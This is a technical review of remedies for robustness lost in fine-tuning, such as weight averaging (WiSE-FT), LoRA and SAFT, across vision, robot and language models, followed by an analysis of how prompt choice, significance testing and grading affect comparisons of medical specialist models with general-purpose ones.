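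WiSE-FT requires the weights of a base model and of a model fine-tuned from it, with matching layers in both. A company that fine-tunes a model through a provider's website and never receives the weights can't use it. Averaging two fine-tuned models isn't a substitute. In *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026), a study of Turkish speech recognition, the averaged model got 8.71% of words wrong, between the original models' 7.95% and 9.18%.

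A newly added output layer has no matching layer in the base model to average with. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) therefore first trains only an output layer on the frozen base, then fine-tunes the whole network and averages the weights from before and after this full fine-tuning. The starting model has already learned from the reference data, so it may be less robust than a true zero-shot model.

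The base model's ability matters more than these technical conditions. Lin and colleagues' theory predicts that averaging with a much weaker model can do worse than using the stronger model alone. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues' tests with CLIP ViT-B/16 and α = 0.5 fit this prediction. After fine-tuning on photographs, the averaged model scored 68.9% on clip art, sketches and paintings, compared with 65.8% for zero-shot CLIP. On wildlife camera images, where zero-shot CLIP scored only 12.7%, fine-tuned models did better without averaging.

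That second result is the opposite of what Wortsman and colleagues found on the same wildlife dataset. In their test, averaging added 6.2 points even though the zero-shot score was only 15.5. They used a larger CLIP model and a different version of F1. A weak base model is therefore a reason to doubt that averaging will help, but it can still help in some cases.

Weight averaging failed more clearly in the Turkish speech study. The researchers tried values of α from 0.3 to 0.7, and errors on their main held-out test set rose steadily as the weights moved towards the base model. The fine-tuned model without averaging did best.

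Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Losing the name before the box*, show that α = 0.5 can fail sharply. They studied object detectors, which draw boxes around objects in an image, fine-tuned on sets of a few hundred images. Fine-tuning made the detectors better at the new task but worse at noticing objects outside it. Giving the original weights a one-quarter share of the average (α = 0.75) recovered some of the lost ability in every case and lowered performance on the new task by at most 2.5 points.

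Lowering α further sharply reduced performance. On one dataset, a detector called YOLOX scored 80.7 after fine-tuning and 80.0 at α = 0.75, but 66.6 at α = 0.5 and 24.2 at α = 0.25. The best α also depended on how much accuracy a user was willing to give up on the new task. It averaged about 0.85 when the user allowed a loss of a quarter of a point, and about 0.64 when the user allowed a loss of five points.

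Averaging only the weights can miss part of the recovery. Some networks also store running averages of their internal signals, and ordinary weight averaging leaves these at their fine-tuned values. In their YOLOX experiments, averaging these values too accounted for between a third and just over half of the recovery.

Averaging still works well when the base model is strong. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned a large CLIP-type model on 200 kinds of birds. On one of its measures, averaging at α = 0.5 raised the score on a separate set of birds from 71.6 to 82.3 and on the original birds from 91.1 to 91.5. On another measure, where scores were far lower, the score on the separate set rose only 1.4 points.

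Training that protects old skills from the start can do better than averaging weights afterwards. *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* trained models to find videos by the order of events, and added one training objective to preserve general search ability and a second to teach the order. The first objective did about as well as WiSE-FT without requiring a choice of α. The whole method beat ordinary training followed by WiSE-FT on most tests, and the paper attributes that extra gain to the second objective.

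Wortsman and colleagues tested only image classification and left language to later work. The shop's specialist would meet the basic conditions for averaging if it were an open language model that writes the label as text, because its base model could already attempt the task from a list of labels. The shop could check how well the base model sorts phone transcripts before deciding whether to average.

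## Which other remedies work, and do they carry over to language models?

Averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning also makes robot-control models more reliable in unfamiliar scenes. In language models, it often recovers skills that fine-tuning damaged, though it can fail after very heavy training. Few experiments test whether it helps a language model handle new data for the same task. The best evidence on that is for another remedy, training only a tiny share of the weights, which raised scores by up to about two points.

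### Robots in unfamiliar scenes

In *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025) started from π0-FAST-DROID, a broadly trained model that controls a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. They fine-tuned it separately on two tasks, using about 50 demonstrations of wiping a whiteboard and about 100 demonstrations of putting plates in a drying rack. The demonstrations for each task came from a single setting. The shifted tests changed the background, the objects or the camera angle.

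Ordinary fine-tuning and several alternatives succeeded in 70% to 80% of trials in the original setting, but in only 30% to 50% on average in the new ones. The averaged model succeeded in nearly 80% of whiteboard trials and more than 60% of plate trials in the new settings. Its results in the original setting were close to those of the other methods, and it did as well as the base model on 44 other tasks.

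The researchers chose the mixing coefficient α from three values by testing them in one unfamiliar scene, then used the same value in two others. A user would therefore need to run some trials outside the original setting. Lowering the learning rate didn't replace averaging. In a simulator, it preserved more of the old skills but gave worse results in new scenes.

Averaging helped more when the base model had been trained more broadly. Yadav and colleagues compared base models trained on 20,000 robot recordings, on 76,000, and on those 76,000 plus a larger private collection. With more pre-training data, averaging produced larger gains in new scenes, while results in the original setting hardly changed. Gains were also smaller in the simulator, where the base model had been trained on only 5,300 recordings.

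### Lost skills in language models

Most experiments with language models measure whether averaging restores abilities on other tasks, which is a slightly different outcome. Preference training, which teaches a model to write answers people like, is one common cause of losing those abilities. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) had OpenLLaMA-3B write several answers to each prompt, scored them with a second model, and trained OpenLLaMA-3B on the best. As the scores rose, the model got worse at translation and reading comprehension.

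They compared averaging with several other remedies, including stopping early and LoRA. Another was a distance penalty, which discourages the weights from moving far during training. One version minimises

task loss + λ Σ|θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ|

where θ₀ᵢ is a weight's original value, θᵢ is its current value and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Every remedy preserved old skills at some cost in preference scores. Averaging the weights from before and after preference training gave a better trade-off than nearly all the others.

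On two of three benchmarks, it also beat mixing pre-training data into the new training, even when the researchers used up to four times as much pre-training data as preference data. That sample was still only about 0.01% of the model's original training data.

Lin and colleagues then split the network into three blocks of layers and chose a separate α for each. They recommend an average α of 0.2, well below the usual 0.5 for WiSE-FT. On Zephyr-7B-β, this raised the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to its own from 8.1% to 9.3%, and the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9. On a second model, the gains were 0.2 and 1.3 points. These gains are small, but performance on the target task did not drop.

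Abro and Tahir (2026) tested newer models and more remedies in *Spectral Unforgetting*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven tasks, one at a time, and measured each resulting model on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least 3 points and 55 rose by at least 3. In the worst case, training Qwen on medical questions cut its score on school mathematics from 93.0% to 1.1%.

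The table shows how much of the damage each remedy undid or avoided, how much of the incidental improvement it kept, and how much of the fine-tuned model's accuracy on the target task remained. All figures are average percentages.

| Remedy | Damage undone or avoided | Incidental gains kept | Target-task accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiSE-FT | 76.3 | 55.8 | 97.5 |
| Distance penalty | 79.3 | 38.7 | 98.6 |
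| LoRA | 85.8 | 4.7 | 94.9 |
| DG-Hard | 80.9 | 73.1 | 97.3 |

WiSE-FT recovered 92% of the loss in the worst case, which brings the mathematics score back to about 86%. LoRA avoided more damage on average but produced almost none of the incidental gains.

Abro and Tahir's method, DG-Hard, breaks the change in each weight matrix into patterns of different strengths. It keeps the strong ones and deletes the rest, on the theory that the weak ones are mostly noise from training. For a square matrix, the cut-off is about 2.86 times the median strength. Suppose three patterns have strengths of 10, 1 and 1. WiSE-FT with α = 0.5 halves them to 5, 0.5 and 0.5, while DG-Hard keeps the 10 and removes the other two. On a combined score, DG-Hard did better for six of the seven Qwen models, but WiSE-FT did better for four of the seven Llama models and tied on two.

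### When averaging fails

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) got much worse results in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They took a programming model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and two reasoning models, OpenThinker-7B and OpenThinker3-7B, and averaged each one's weights with those of the checkpoint from which its training had started. Mixing in even a small share of the original weights made Qwen2.5-Coder worse and OpenThinker3 much worse. OpenThinker-7B improved slightly overall, but got some questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly.

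Harmon and colleagues suspect that training had moved the weights too far for averaging to work. That would fit Qwen2.5-Coder, whose developers continued its pre-training on web-scale data. A specialist trained on 27,000 customer messages has probably moved much less, so the more favourable results of Abro and Tahir are likely the better guide for the shop.

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, avoid a distant starting point by averaging two stages of the same fine-tuning run. Their aim was to keep a model's answers varied, which matters when it can try a problem several times. If a model solves a problem with probability ρ on each attempt, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is

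1 − (1 − ρ)ᴷ

Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, while another always solves the first and never the second. Both average 50% with a single attempt per problem. With four attempts, the first model's average rises to about 94%, while the second's stays at 50%. As small Gemma and Qwen models were fine-tuned on mathematics, their single-attempt scores improved, but their scores with many attempts eventually fell. An equally weighted average of an early and a late checkpoint did well on both measures.

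Only one of these experiments tested a data shift. Dang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a broad set of mathematics, science and programming questions and tested it on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. Averaging again improved both measures. However, the training data already included mathematics, and neither averaged checkpoint was the original model, so the result provides little evidence about whether averaging can recover a base model's robustness.

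### What the alternatives change

Several other remedies work during training. *SAFT* (Nguyen, Uhlich and colleagues, 2024) compared them on one version of CLIP, using only 16 training pictures per ImageNet class. Shifted accuracy in the table is averaged over four of the natural shifts that Wortsman and colleagues used to test WiSE-FT.

| Method | What it changes | ImageNet | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
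| Zero-shot CLIP | Nothing | 66.7% | 57.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | All weights | 71.6% | 56.2% |
| LP-FT | Output layer first, then the image encoder too | 71.7% | 54.1% |
| LoRA | Small added matrices | 72.7% | 60.5% |
| FLYP | All weights, using the pre-training objective | 73.3% | 60.5% |
| WiSE-FT | Averages old and new weights | 73.9% | 60.6% |
| SAFT | 0.1% of the weights | 72.7% | 61.3% |

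The last four methods are less than a point apart on shifted data, so the table gives little reason to prefer one over the others. WiSE-FT was the most accurate on ImageNet itself.

Linear probing then fine-tuning (LP-FT) did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in this comparison. Kumar and colleagues recommended LP-FT to stop a random output layer from distorting good features, and in their tests it was about 10 points more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on shifted data. Here, ordinary fine-tuning had no random output layer because it used CLIP's captions to score the classes, while LP-FT learned an output layer from very few pictures. With a smaller CLIP model, Nguyen and colleagues found that a layer learned this way scored 36.2% on shifted data, compared with 47.8% for the captions.

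LP-FT still trailed WiSE-FT without the 16-picture limit. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) reports 81.7% on ImageNet for both methods, but on the same four shifts LP-FT averaged 60.5% and WiSE-FT averaged 64.4%. LP-FT is therefore most useful for models that need a new output layer, and a language model that writes its label as text doesn't need one.

FLYP, short for "finetune like you pretrain", fine-tunes CLIP with the same kind of training that produced it. It turns each label into a caption and trains the model to match pictures with captions, whereas ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to choose among fixed classes. This remedy would change little for a language model that learns to write labels, because the model is already predicting the next token, as it did in pre-training.

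SAFT (sparse adaptation for fine-tuning) picks the weights to train in three steps.

1. For each training example, calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error.
2. Average these effects over all the examples, keeping their signs.
3. Train the 0.1% of weights with the largest average effect, positive or negative, and freeze the rest.

If two examples have effects of +2 and −2 on a weight, the average is zero and the weight stays frozen. A weight with effects of +1 and +1 has an average of 1, so it's more likely to be chosen for training. This selection matters, since training a random 0.1% of the weights gave only 58.4% on shifted data, about 3 points less than SAFT.

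A model soup averages the weights of several models fine-tuned from the same base with different training settings. *Model soups* (2022) found that soups could reach combinations of reference and shifted accuracy that WiSE-FT couldn't reach with a single fine-tuned model. Averaging the soup with the base model improved shifted accuracy further. A soup takes no more compute to run than one model, but making it requires training every model in the average.

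Averaging two models' outputs worked about as well for CLIP as averaging their weights, though it means running both models. The models don't need matching weights, which is an advantage for language models.

### The same remedies on text

Nguyen and colleagues also ran SAFT and LoRA on BOSS, the five-task benchmark on which small specialist models lost far more accuracy than text-davinci-003. They used T5-large for four tasks and DeBERTa-large for entity recognition. The table shows average scores on the shifted datasets, in percent. The last column shows the earlier text-davinci-003 scores from Yuan and colleagues.

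| Task | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | LoRA | SAFT | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 37.9 | 56.2 | 57.7 | 58.3 | 73.7 |
| Toxic comments | 54.3 | 65.2 | 64.8 | 66.7 | 68.3 |
| Language inference | 32.7 | 46.2 | 46.8 | 48.2 | 53.2 |
| Entity recognition | 42.1 | 54.6 | 56.6 | 56.5 | 48.5 |
| Question answering | 20.5 | 50.9 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 60.6 |

SAFT scored 1.4 to 2.1 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning on shifted data and 0.1 to 2.8 points lower on reference data. LoRA's effect on shifted data ranged from a loss of half a point to a gain of two points. These gains are probably a little too high, because the reported results use the settings that did best on the shifted datasets. A shop without labelled phone transcripts couldn't choose its settings that way.

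Even these small gains seem to conflict with the 2022 finding by Awadalla and colleagues that LoRA and similar methods made question-answering models no more robust. They also saw no noticeable improvement from RXF and FreeLB, which train models on slightly altered inputs to make them more robust.

The two results don't necessarily conflict. On question answering, LoRA and SAFT gained only 1.1 and 1.6 points over ordinary fine-tuning on shifted data, and their SQuAD scores stayed within 0.3 points of it. Awadalla and colleagues could easily have missed an effect this small, because they judged robustness by whether models stood out from the trend for fully fine-tuned models, and they trained most models only once. Their study predates SAFT and didn't include WiSE-FT, so it doesn't rule out either, but it does make large gains from LoRA alone unlikely.

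### Mixing in general data and combining remedies

Another option is to include general examples in the fine-tuning data, so that the model keeps training on its old skills. In the robot experiments of Yadav and colleagues, this almost always helped the model keep its other skills, but it didn't always help with new versions of the target task. Combining it with averaging worked better than averaging alone in nearly every test. The researchers suggest that mixed data stops the model from fitting the few demonstrations too closely, while averaging applies the base model's broader knowledge to the new task.

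*Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025) also reports that robot models coped better with new scenes and instructions after training on a mix of robot data and general questions about images. The design also kept a copy of the original image features and wrote robot actions as text, so the improvement can't be attributed to the mixed data alone.

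Combining remedies doesn't always help. Nguyen and colleagues saw no improvement in early tests when they applied WiSE-FT to a SAFT model. SAFT already keeps 99.9% of the weights at their original values, so averaging may have little left to restore. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* trained CLIP on partly covered pictures and found that adding WiSE-FT didn't necessarily improve accuracy on both the reference data and the shifted data.

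Adjusting only a language model's final scores also has limited effect. In *Less Loss, Fixed Weights*, Yang (2026) compared 14 language models with their base models and tried to undo their losses on ordinary web text. A fixed bonus or penalty for each token recovered less than 10% of the loss. Adding a temperature, which makes all predictions more or less confident, raised this to at most 36%. The same correction recovered 29% in a simulation with purely random damage, so the 36% doesn't show that fine-tuning had merely shifted the scores. Models with further pre-training on mathematics lost the most and recovered almost nothing.

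*HyperRepair* (2026) adds a separate repair network without changing the specialist's weights. Switching the repair off restores the specialist's original predictions exactly, so the shop could turn it on only for messages outside the specialist's usual work.

### What averaging can't supply

A company can't average the weights of its small specialist with those of a closed frontier model, because it doesn't have the frontier model's weights and they wouldn't match anyway. A weight matrix in a small language model might be 768 by 768, while one in GPT-3 is 12,288 by 12,288, so most of the larger model's weights have no counterpart. Even matrices of the same size don't correspond if the two models were pre-trained separately.

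The shop could instead average the two models' outputs, if the frontier model gives a probability for each label. If the specialist gives "delivery" 60% and "refund" 40%, and the frontier model gives them 20% and 80%, an even average gives "refund" 60% and "delivery" 40%. But the shop would then pay for a frontier model on every message, which removes much of the reason for having a specialist.

Averaging also can't add facts that neither model has learned. If the shop starts selling through a new delivery service unknown to both the base model and the specialist, the shop has to describe the service in the prompt or in new training data, whatever the value of α.

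Protecting the base model can interfere with learning something new. Many remedies treat words to which the base model assigns low probability as the main cause of forgetting. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports that, because of this, existing remedies often do worse than ordinary fine-tuning when the new task consists of learning unfamiliar names, facts or grammar.

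For these reasons, restoring a base model's robustness is a much smaller goal than matching a frontier model's. On the four BOSS tasks that used T5-large, fine-tuning raised accuracy on shifted data by 11 to 30 points, so restoring the base model's average performance would not have helped. SAFT improved the fine-tuned model a little more, but on sentiment the model still trailed text-davinci-003, a 2022 model, by 15 points.

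The shop can find out which situation it's in by testing its base model, its specialist and a frontier model on the same labelled phone transcripts. If the base model sorts 80% correctly and the specialist 75%, fine-tuning has reduced accuracy on the transcripts, and averaging the two models might recover it. If the base model sorts 60% correctly, the specialist 75% and the frontier model 90%, averaging is unlikely to close the 15-point gap between the specialist and the frontier model. The shop would then do better to label some phone transcripts for training, start from a stronger base model or send the transcripts to the frontier model.

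## Do narrow benchmarks overstate the advantage of specialists?

Narrow benchmarks often overstate the advantage of specialists. In medicine, much of the specialists' apparent lead over their base models disappeared once researchers gave each model a prompt that suited it and stopped counting chance differences as wins. Some tests understate the advantage instead, because strict grading can mark a specialist's correct answers wrong. The newest medical models seem modestly better than their base models.

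Medicine is a good test case because developers have made medical versions of many open models, so researchers can compare each version with its base model. Most of these medical versions were trained on research articles, clinical guidelines or exam questions, so they are much broader than the shop's message classifier.

### Tests outside the training data

Developers of medical models usually report scores on questions from medical licensing exams. In *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models*, Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024) chose tests that were probably absent from the specialists' fine-tuning data. These included 347 case questions from the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) and 140 from the Journal of the American Medical Association (JAMA). Each question describes a patient and offers several answers. The researchers expected the medical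 models to score higher than the general-purpose ones. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Specialist | Generalist | JAMA, specialist | JAMA, generalist | NEJM, specialist | NEJM, generalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 66.4 | 65.0 | 74.1 | 74.6 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 17.9 | 57.1 | 30.0 | 64.3 |
| JSL-MedMNX-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 53.6 | 52.1 | 46.7 | 46.4 |
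| BioMistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 27.9 | 52.1 | 37.2 | 46.4 |
| Med42-70B | Llama-2-70B-chat | 52.9 | 45.7 | 56.5 | 43.5 |
| ClinicalCamel-70B | Llama-2-70B-chat | 49.3 | 45.7 | 38.9 | 43.5 |
| Meditron-7B | Llama-2-7B-chat | 12.9 | 44.3 | 4.9 | 26.8 |

According to Dorfner and colleagues, the OpenBioLLM models had the best results on licensing-exam questions at the time. On the journal cases, OpenBioLLM-70B did about as well as Llama-3-70B-Instruct, answering two more JAMA questions correctly and about two fewer NEJM questions. The smaller OpenBioLLM-8B did far worse than its general-purpose counterpart on both sets.

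Med42-70B is the clearest success for medical training, with a 13-point lead over a 2023 model on the NEJM cases. But Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from 2024 with about a ninth as many weights, beat Med42-70B on cases from both journals.

OpenBioLLM-70B did worse on tasks that required writing. When the models had to list a patient's problems from clinical notes, it scored 17.7 on a measure of matching medical terms, while Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 29.1. The specialist may have understood the notes less well, but writing longer answers could also lower such a score.

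The low scores of the small specialists raise a similar doubt. A model with no medical knowledge could still score about 20% to 25% by guessing among four or five options. Meditron-7B's 4.9% is so far below this that many of its answers must have been unusable. Three of the medical models, including Meditron-7B, produced nothing comprehensible at first, and Dorfner and colleagues rearranged the prompt for those three. They describe no such change for OpenBioLLM-8B, whose 17.9% on the JAMA cases is also below the score expected from guessing.

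Some of the pairs are also less closely matched than they look. Developers built OpenBioLLM-8B from the base Llama-3-8B model, but the comparison used the version that Meta had trained further to follow instructions. The 34-point gap on the NEJM cases therefore includes any effect of that extra training.

### How an unequal comparison creates wins

In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) compared each of seven medical language models with the exact model it was made from, using 13 sets of multiple-choice medical questions.

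1. They chose a prompt for each model separately. They combined 11 layouts with 10 sets of three solved examples and kept the combination that gave the best accuracy on a set of practice questions. In zero-shot use, they chose only the layout. If a developer had recommended a complete layout, they kept it.
2. They gave both models the same n test questions and calculated the difference in accuracy, D = (1/n) Σ [s(i) − g(i)]. Here s(i) is 1 if the specialist answered question i correctly and 0 if it didn't, and g(i) is the same for the generalist.
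3. They drew n questions at random from the test, allowing repeats, and calculated D again. They did this 10,000 times to see how much D depends on which questions happen to be in the test.
4. They took the middle 95% of these values. If the whole range was above zero, the specialist won. If it was all below zero, the specialist lost. Any other result was a tie.

Suppose a test has 100 questions, and the specialist gets 75 right and the generalist 72. They disagree on 15 questions, of which the specialist gets nine right and the generalist six. The range for D runs from about −5 to +11 points, which includes zero, so this is a tie. A paper that compared only the two accuracies would report a win for the specialist.

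Jeong and colleagues then repeated the comparison with two flaws that they say are common in published work. One was tuning the prompt for the specialist and giving the generalist the same prompt, and the other was skipping the significance test. The table shows the results as percentages of all pairings of a model with a test. The figures for specialist-only prompts with a significance test are totals of the paper's results for individual models, and the zero-shot figure among them covers six of the seven models.

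| Prompt tuned for | Significance test | Solved examples | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each model | Yes | None | 9.0 | 56.2 | 34.8 |
| Specialist only | Yes | None | 37.2 | 48.7 | 14.1 |
| Specialist only | No | None | 74.2 | 0 | 25.8 |
| Each model | Yes | Three | 12.4 | 49.4 | 38.2 |
| Specialist only | Yes | Three | 23.6 | 64.0 | 12.4 |

The two flaws together raised the specialists' zero-shot win rate from 9.0% to 74.2% in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the study. The rise was almost the same in the 2024 paper, from 9.4% to 70.5%.

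Changing only the prompt could reverse the result. In zero-shot use, OpenBioLLM-8B lost to its base model on seven of the 13 tests and won none when each model had its own prompt. When both used the prompt that suited OpenBioLLM-8B, it won nine and lost none.

The differences between prompts could be trivial. On one test, the instructions were identical, but Clinical Camel did best with asterisks around the word "Question" and an equals sign after it, while its base model, Llama 2, did best with hash marks before the word and a colon after it. When the prompts included three solved examples, using Clinical Camel's prompts for both models raised its win rate from 0% to 54.5% and cut its loss rate from 36.4% to 0%.

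Skipping the significance test had a large effect even when each model had its own prompt. LLaVA-Med, a medical image-and-text model that MedVLMBench also tested, beat its base model on 12.5% of image tests with the significance test and on 62.5% without it. Skipping the test doesn't always favor the specialist, because chance differences can also count as losses.

The fairer procedure has weaknesses too. Nine of the 13 tests had only 11 to 33 practice questions, too few to identify the best of 110 prompts reliably. This may be why, with three solved examples, BioMistral-7B won six tests when its base model had its own prompt but none when the base model used BioMistral's, the opposite of what one would expect. Jeong and colleagues also did not correct for the large number of comparisons, so about two of the specialists' eight zero-shot wins could be due to chance.

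### Wrong answer or wrong format?

Jeong and colleagues also ran the tests in a second way, which helps separate a lack of knowledge from a failure to answer properly. In the ordinary version, the model wrote freely, and a program looked for an exact match with the correct option. The program marked the model wrong if it repeated the whole list or chose two options. In the restricted version, the model's answer was whichever letter, A, B, C or D, it gave the highest probability. Every model therefore gave a valid answer, however badly it followed instructions.

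| Answer | Solved examples | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | None | 9.0 | 56.2 | 34.8 |
| Letter only | None | 16.9 | 68.5 | 14.6 |
| Free text | Three | 12.4 | 49.4 | 38.2 |
| Letter only | Three | 11.2 | 74.2 | 14.6 |

When the models could answer only with a letter, the specialists lost less than half as often as when they wrote freely, and they won about as often as they lost. Most of the apparent harm from medical training therefore came from the form of the answers. Given three solved examples, Meditron-7B lost 10 of 13 tests when it wrote freely and none when it had to choose a letter.

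OpenBioLLM-8B improved much less. In zero-shot use, it lost seven tests when answering in free text and still lost six when answering with letters only, without winning any. The answer format therefore does not seem to explain its whole deficit. Its 34-point gap on the NEJM cases probably comes from lost ability, unusable answers and the stronger comparison model, but neither study measures how much each contributed.

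*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in building a large set of medical benchmarks. In early runs, the scoring program marked correct answers wrong because of their format. Small models and medically fine-tuned ones ignored the formatting instructions most often, though even OpenAI's GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt asked for a short answer.

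A more tolerant grader accepts an option's letter, its exact text, or both. It ignores differences in capitals and punctuation, removes leftover reasoning, and is designed to recognise negation, so that "not B" doesn't count as B.

Strict grading can reverse a ranking. Suppose a specialist chooses the correct option for 85 of 100 questions but words ten of those answers in an unexpected way, while a generalist gets 80 right in the requested format. A strict grader gives the specialist 75 and the generalist 80.

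### The best evidence for medical training

*Medmarks*, from May 2026, provides the strongest evidence that specialist medical models are better than general-purpose ones. It tests 61 models, six of them medical, on 30 benchmarks. Warner and colleagues left out older medical models because those models and the base models underlying them were badly outdated.

The ranking uses a win rate, a weighted average of how often a model beats the others. The table shows the results on benchmarks whose answers a program can check.

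| Specialist | Generalist | Specialist's win rate | Generalist's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 0.378 | 0.321 |
| MedGemma 4B 1.5 | Gemma 3 4B | 0.376 | 0.321 |
| MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | 0.502 | 0.461 |
| AntAngelMed 100B | Ling Flash 2.0 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Baichuan-M2 32B | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.552 | 0.500 |
| Baichuan-M3 235B | Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.598 | 0.603 |

Five of the six specialists beat their general-purpose counterparts, and according to the paper, the gains hold on most of the benchmarks. The three MedGemma results are the most convincing. The evidence for AntAngelMed is weaker, because it nearly ties with Ling Flash 2.0 in another table in the same paper (0.489 to 0.487). Baichuan-M2's lead over Qwen2.5 may not come from medical training, because unlike Qwen2.5, it can reason at length before it answers.

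A developer could have trained a medical model on questions from some of these benchmarks, since eight of the 30 come with public training sets, including the exam collections MedQA and MedMCQA. The comparison doesn't separate these eight from the rest, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from familiar material. Familiar training sets can't explain all of the gain, since it appeared on most of the 30 benchmarks. But many of the other benchmarks also use exam-style questions, so practice on one could help with another.

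Newer general-purpose models caught up quickly. Qwen3 30B, a later general-purpose reasoning model of similar size to Baichuan-M2, scored 0.559 and narrowly beat it. Qwen3 14B, another such model, has about half as many weights as MedGemma 27B but scored well above it, at 0.544. A company choosing a model in 2026 could therefore gain more from a better base model than from medical training, though combining the two might work best.

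On questions that require a written answer, the Baichuan models were ahead. Baichuan-M2 scored 0.476 against 0.413 for Qwen3 30B, and Baichuan-M3 scored 0.568 against 0.516 for Qwen3 235B. These results don't fit the idea that medical training mainly helps a model answer multiple-choice exam questions.

*BRIDGE* (2025) tested 95 language models on real clinical text and found that most medical versions did worse than their general-purpose counterparts. The results may differ from those of *Medmarks* because the tests differ, but medical models may also have improved between the two studies.

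### Two opposite verdicts on clinical AI tools

Doctors can also use commercial AI tools designed for clinical questions, such as OpenEvidence. Two studies reached opposite conclusions about whether these tools beat general-purpose models.

In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), Vishwanath and colleagues report that three frontier models beat two clinical tools on tests of medical knowledge, agreement with clinicians and clinicians' real queries. Feng, Patel and colleagues got the opposite result in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (June 2026), and they describe how the two studies' designs differed.

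| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of real queries | An organisation's version of ChatGPT | OpenEvidence |
| Graders | 12 physicians at one institution | 149 physicians in 36 US states |
| Grading | Each answer alone, on a four-point scale | Two answers side by side |
| Specialty of grader and question | No known matching | Matched |
| Higher-rated side | Frontier models | OpenEvidence |

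Feng and colleagues used 620 queries that physicians had sent to OpenEvidence in a single week. Graders compared answers from OpenEvidence, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 without knowing which system had written them. All three general-purpose models have since been superseded. The main measure was

win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

OpenEvidence scored +24.7% on accuracy, compared with −1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, −2.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −21.1% for GPT-5.5. It also scored highest on clinical usefulness, source quality, ease of checking and completeness. But graders preferred its accuracy in only 38.1% of comparisons with Claude, and in the rest they preferred Claude or rated the two about equal.

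In each study, the kind of system that had supplied the queries won. This may be a coincidence, but there is good reason to expect it, since doctors probably take different questions to different tools and a company can adapt its product to the questions its users ask. Feng and colleagues also used 187 questions from HealthBench, a benchmark from OpenAI. OpenEvidence won there too, but its lead on accuracy shrank from 24.7 to 14.1 points.

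OpenEvidence collected the data and ran the survey under a plan agreed with researchers who, according to the paper, are not affiliated with the company. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 completed the evaluation. Just over half of those had OpenEvidence accounts. Physicians without accounts also preferred its answers, though by a smaller margin.

Answer length also affected the ratings. Every system got a positive score for accuracy when its answer was the longer one, and GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83.4% of its comparisons. OpenEvidence's answers were about as long as Claude's and Gemini's, so length can't explain its lead over those two.

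Neither study isolates the effect of fine-tuning, because the performance of a tool like OpenEvidence may come more from search than from further training. *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024) describes OpenEvidence as a system that looks up medical literature and gives it to a language model. In that study, 24% of OpenEvidence's answers were relevant and evidence-based, compared with 2% to 10% for general-purpose models used alone.

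Feng and colleagues let the frontier models search the web, so search access alone can't explain the 2026 result. A better choice of medical sources could explain it, since OpenEvidence's lead was largest on source quality. The frontier models also received the questions with little prompt engineering, while OpenEvidence had adapted its product to such questions. This resembles the unequal prompting in the comparisons of medical models, although it reflects what a doctor would get from each product without any effort.

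### When a language model does the grading

Feng and colleagues also asked the three frontier models to grade the same pairs of answers. The models agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was generally best but often ranked the others differently, and GPT-5.5 clearly preferred its own answers. On a scale from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings), agreement with the physicians averaged −0.20 for GPT-5.5, 0.27 for Claude and 0.47 for Gemini. Combining the three models' grades did not solve the problem, as agreement was −0.07.

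This weakens the evidence from written answers in *Medmarks*, where GPT-5 mini was one of the judges on nearly every benchmark. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 took the top two places, and a preference by GPT-5 mini for familiar writing could have contributed. There is less reason to expect such a preference to favour the Baichuan models over Qwen3, so their lead over Qwen3 is probably more reliable than the overall ranking.

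### Shared sources, leaked questions and weak opponents

Test and training data from the same source favour the specialist, because shortcuts such as SciFact's empty evidence fields work on both.

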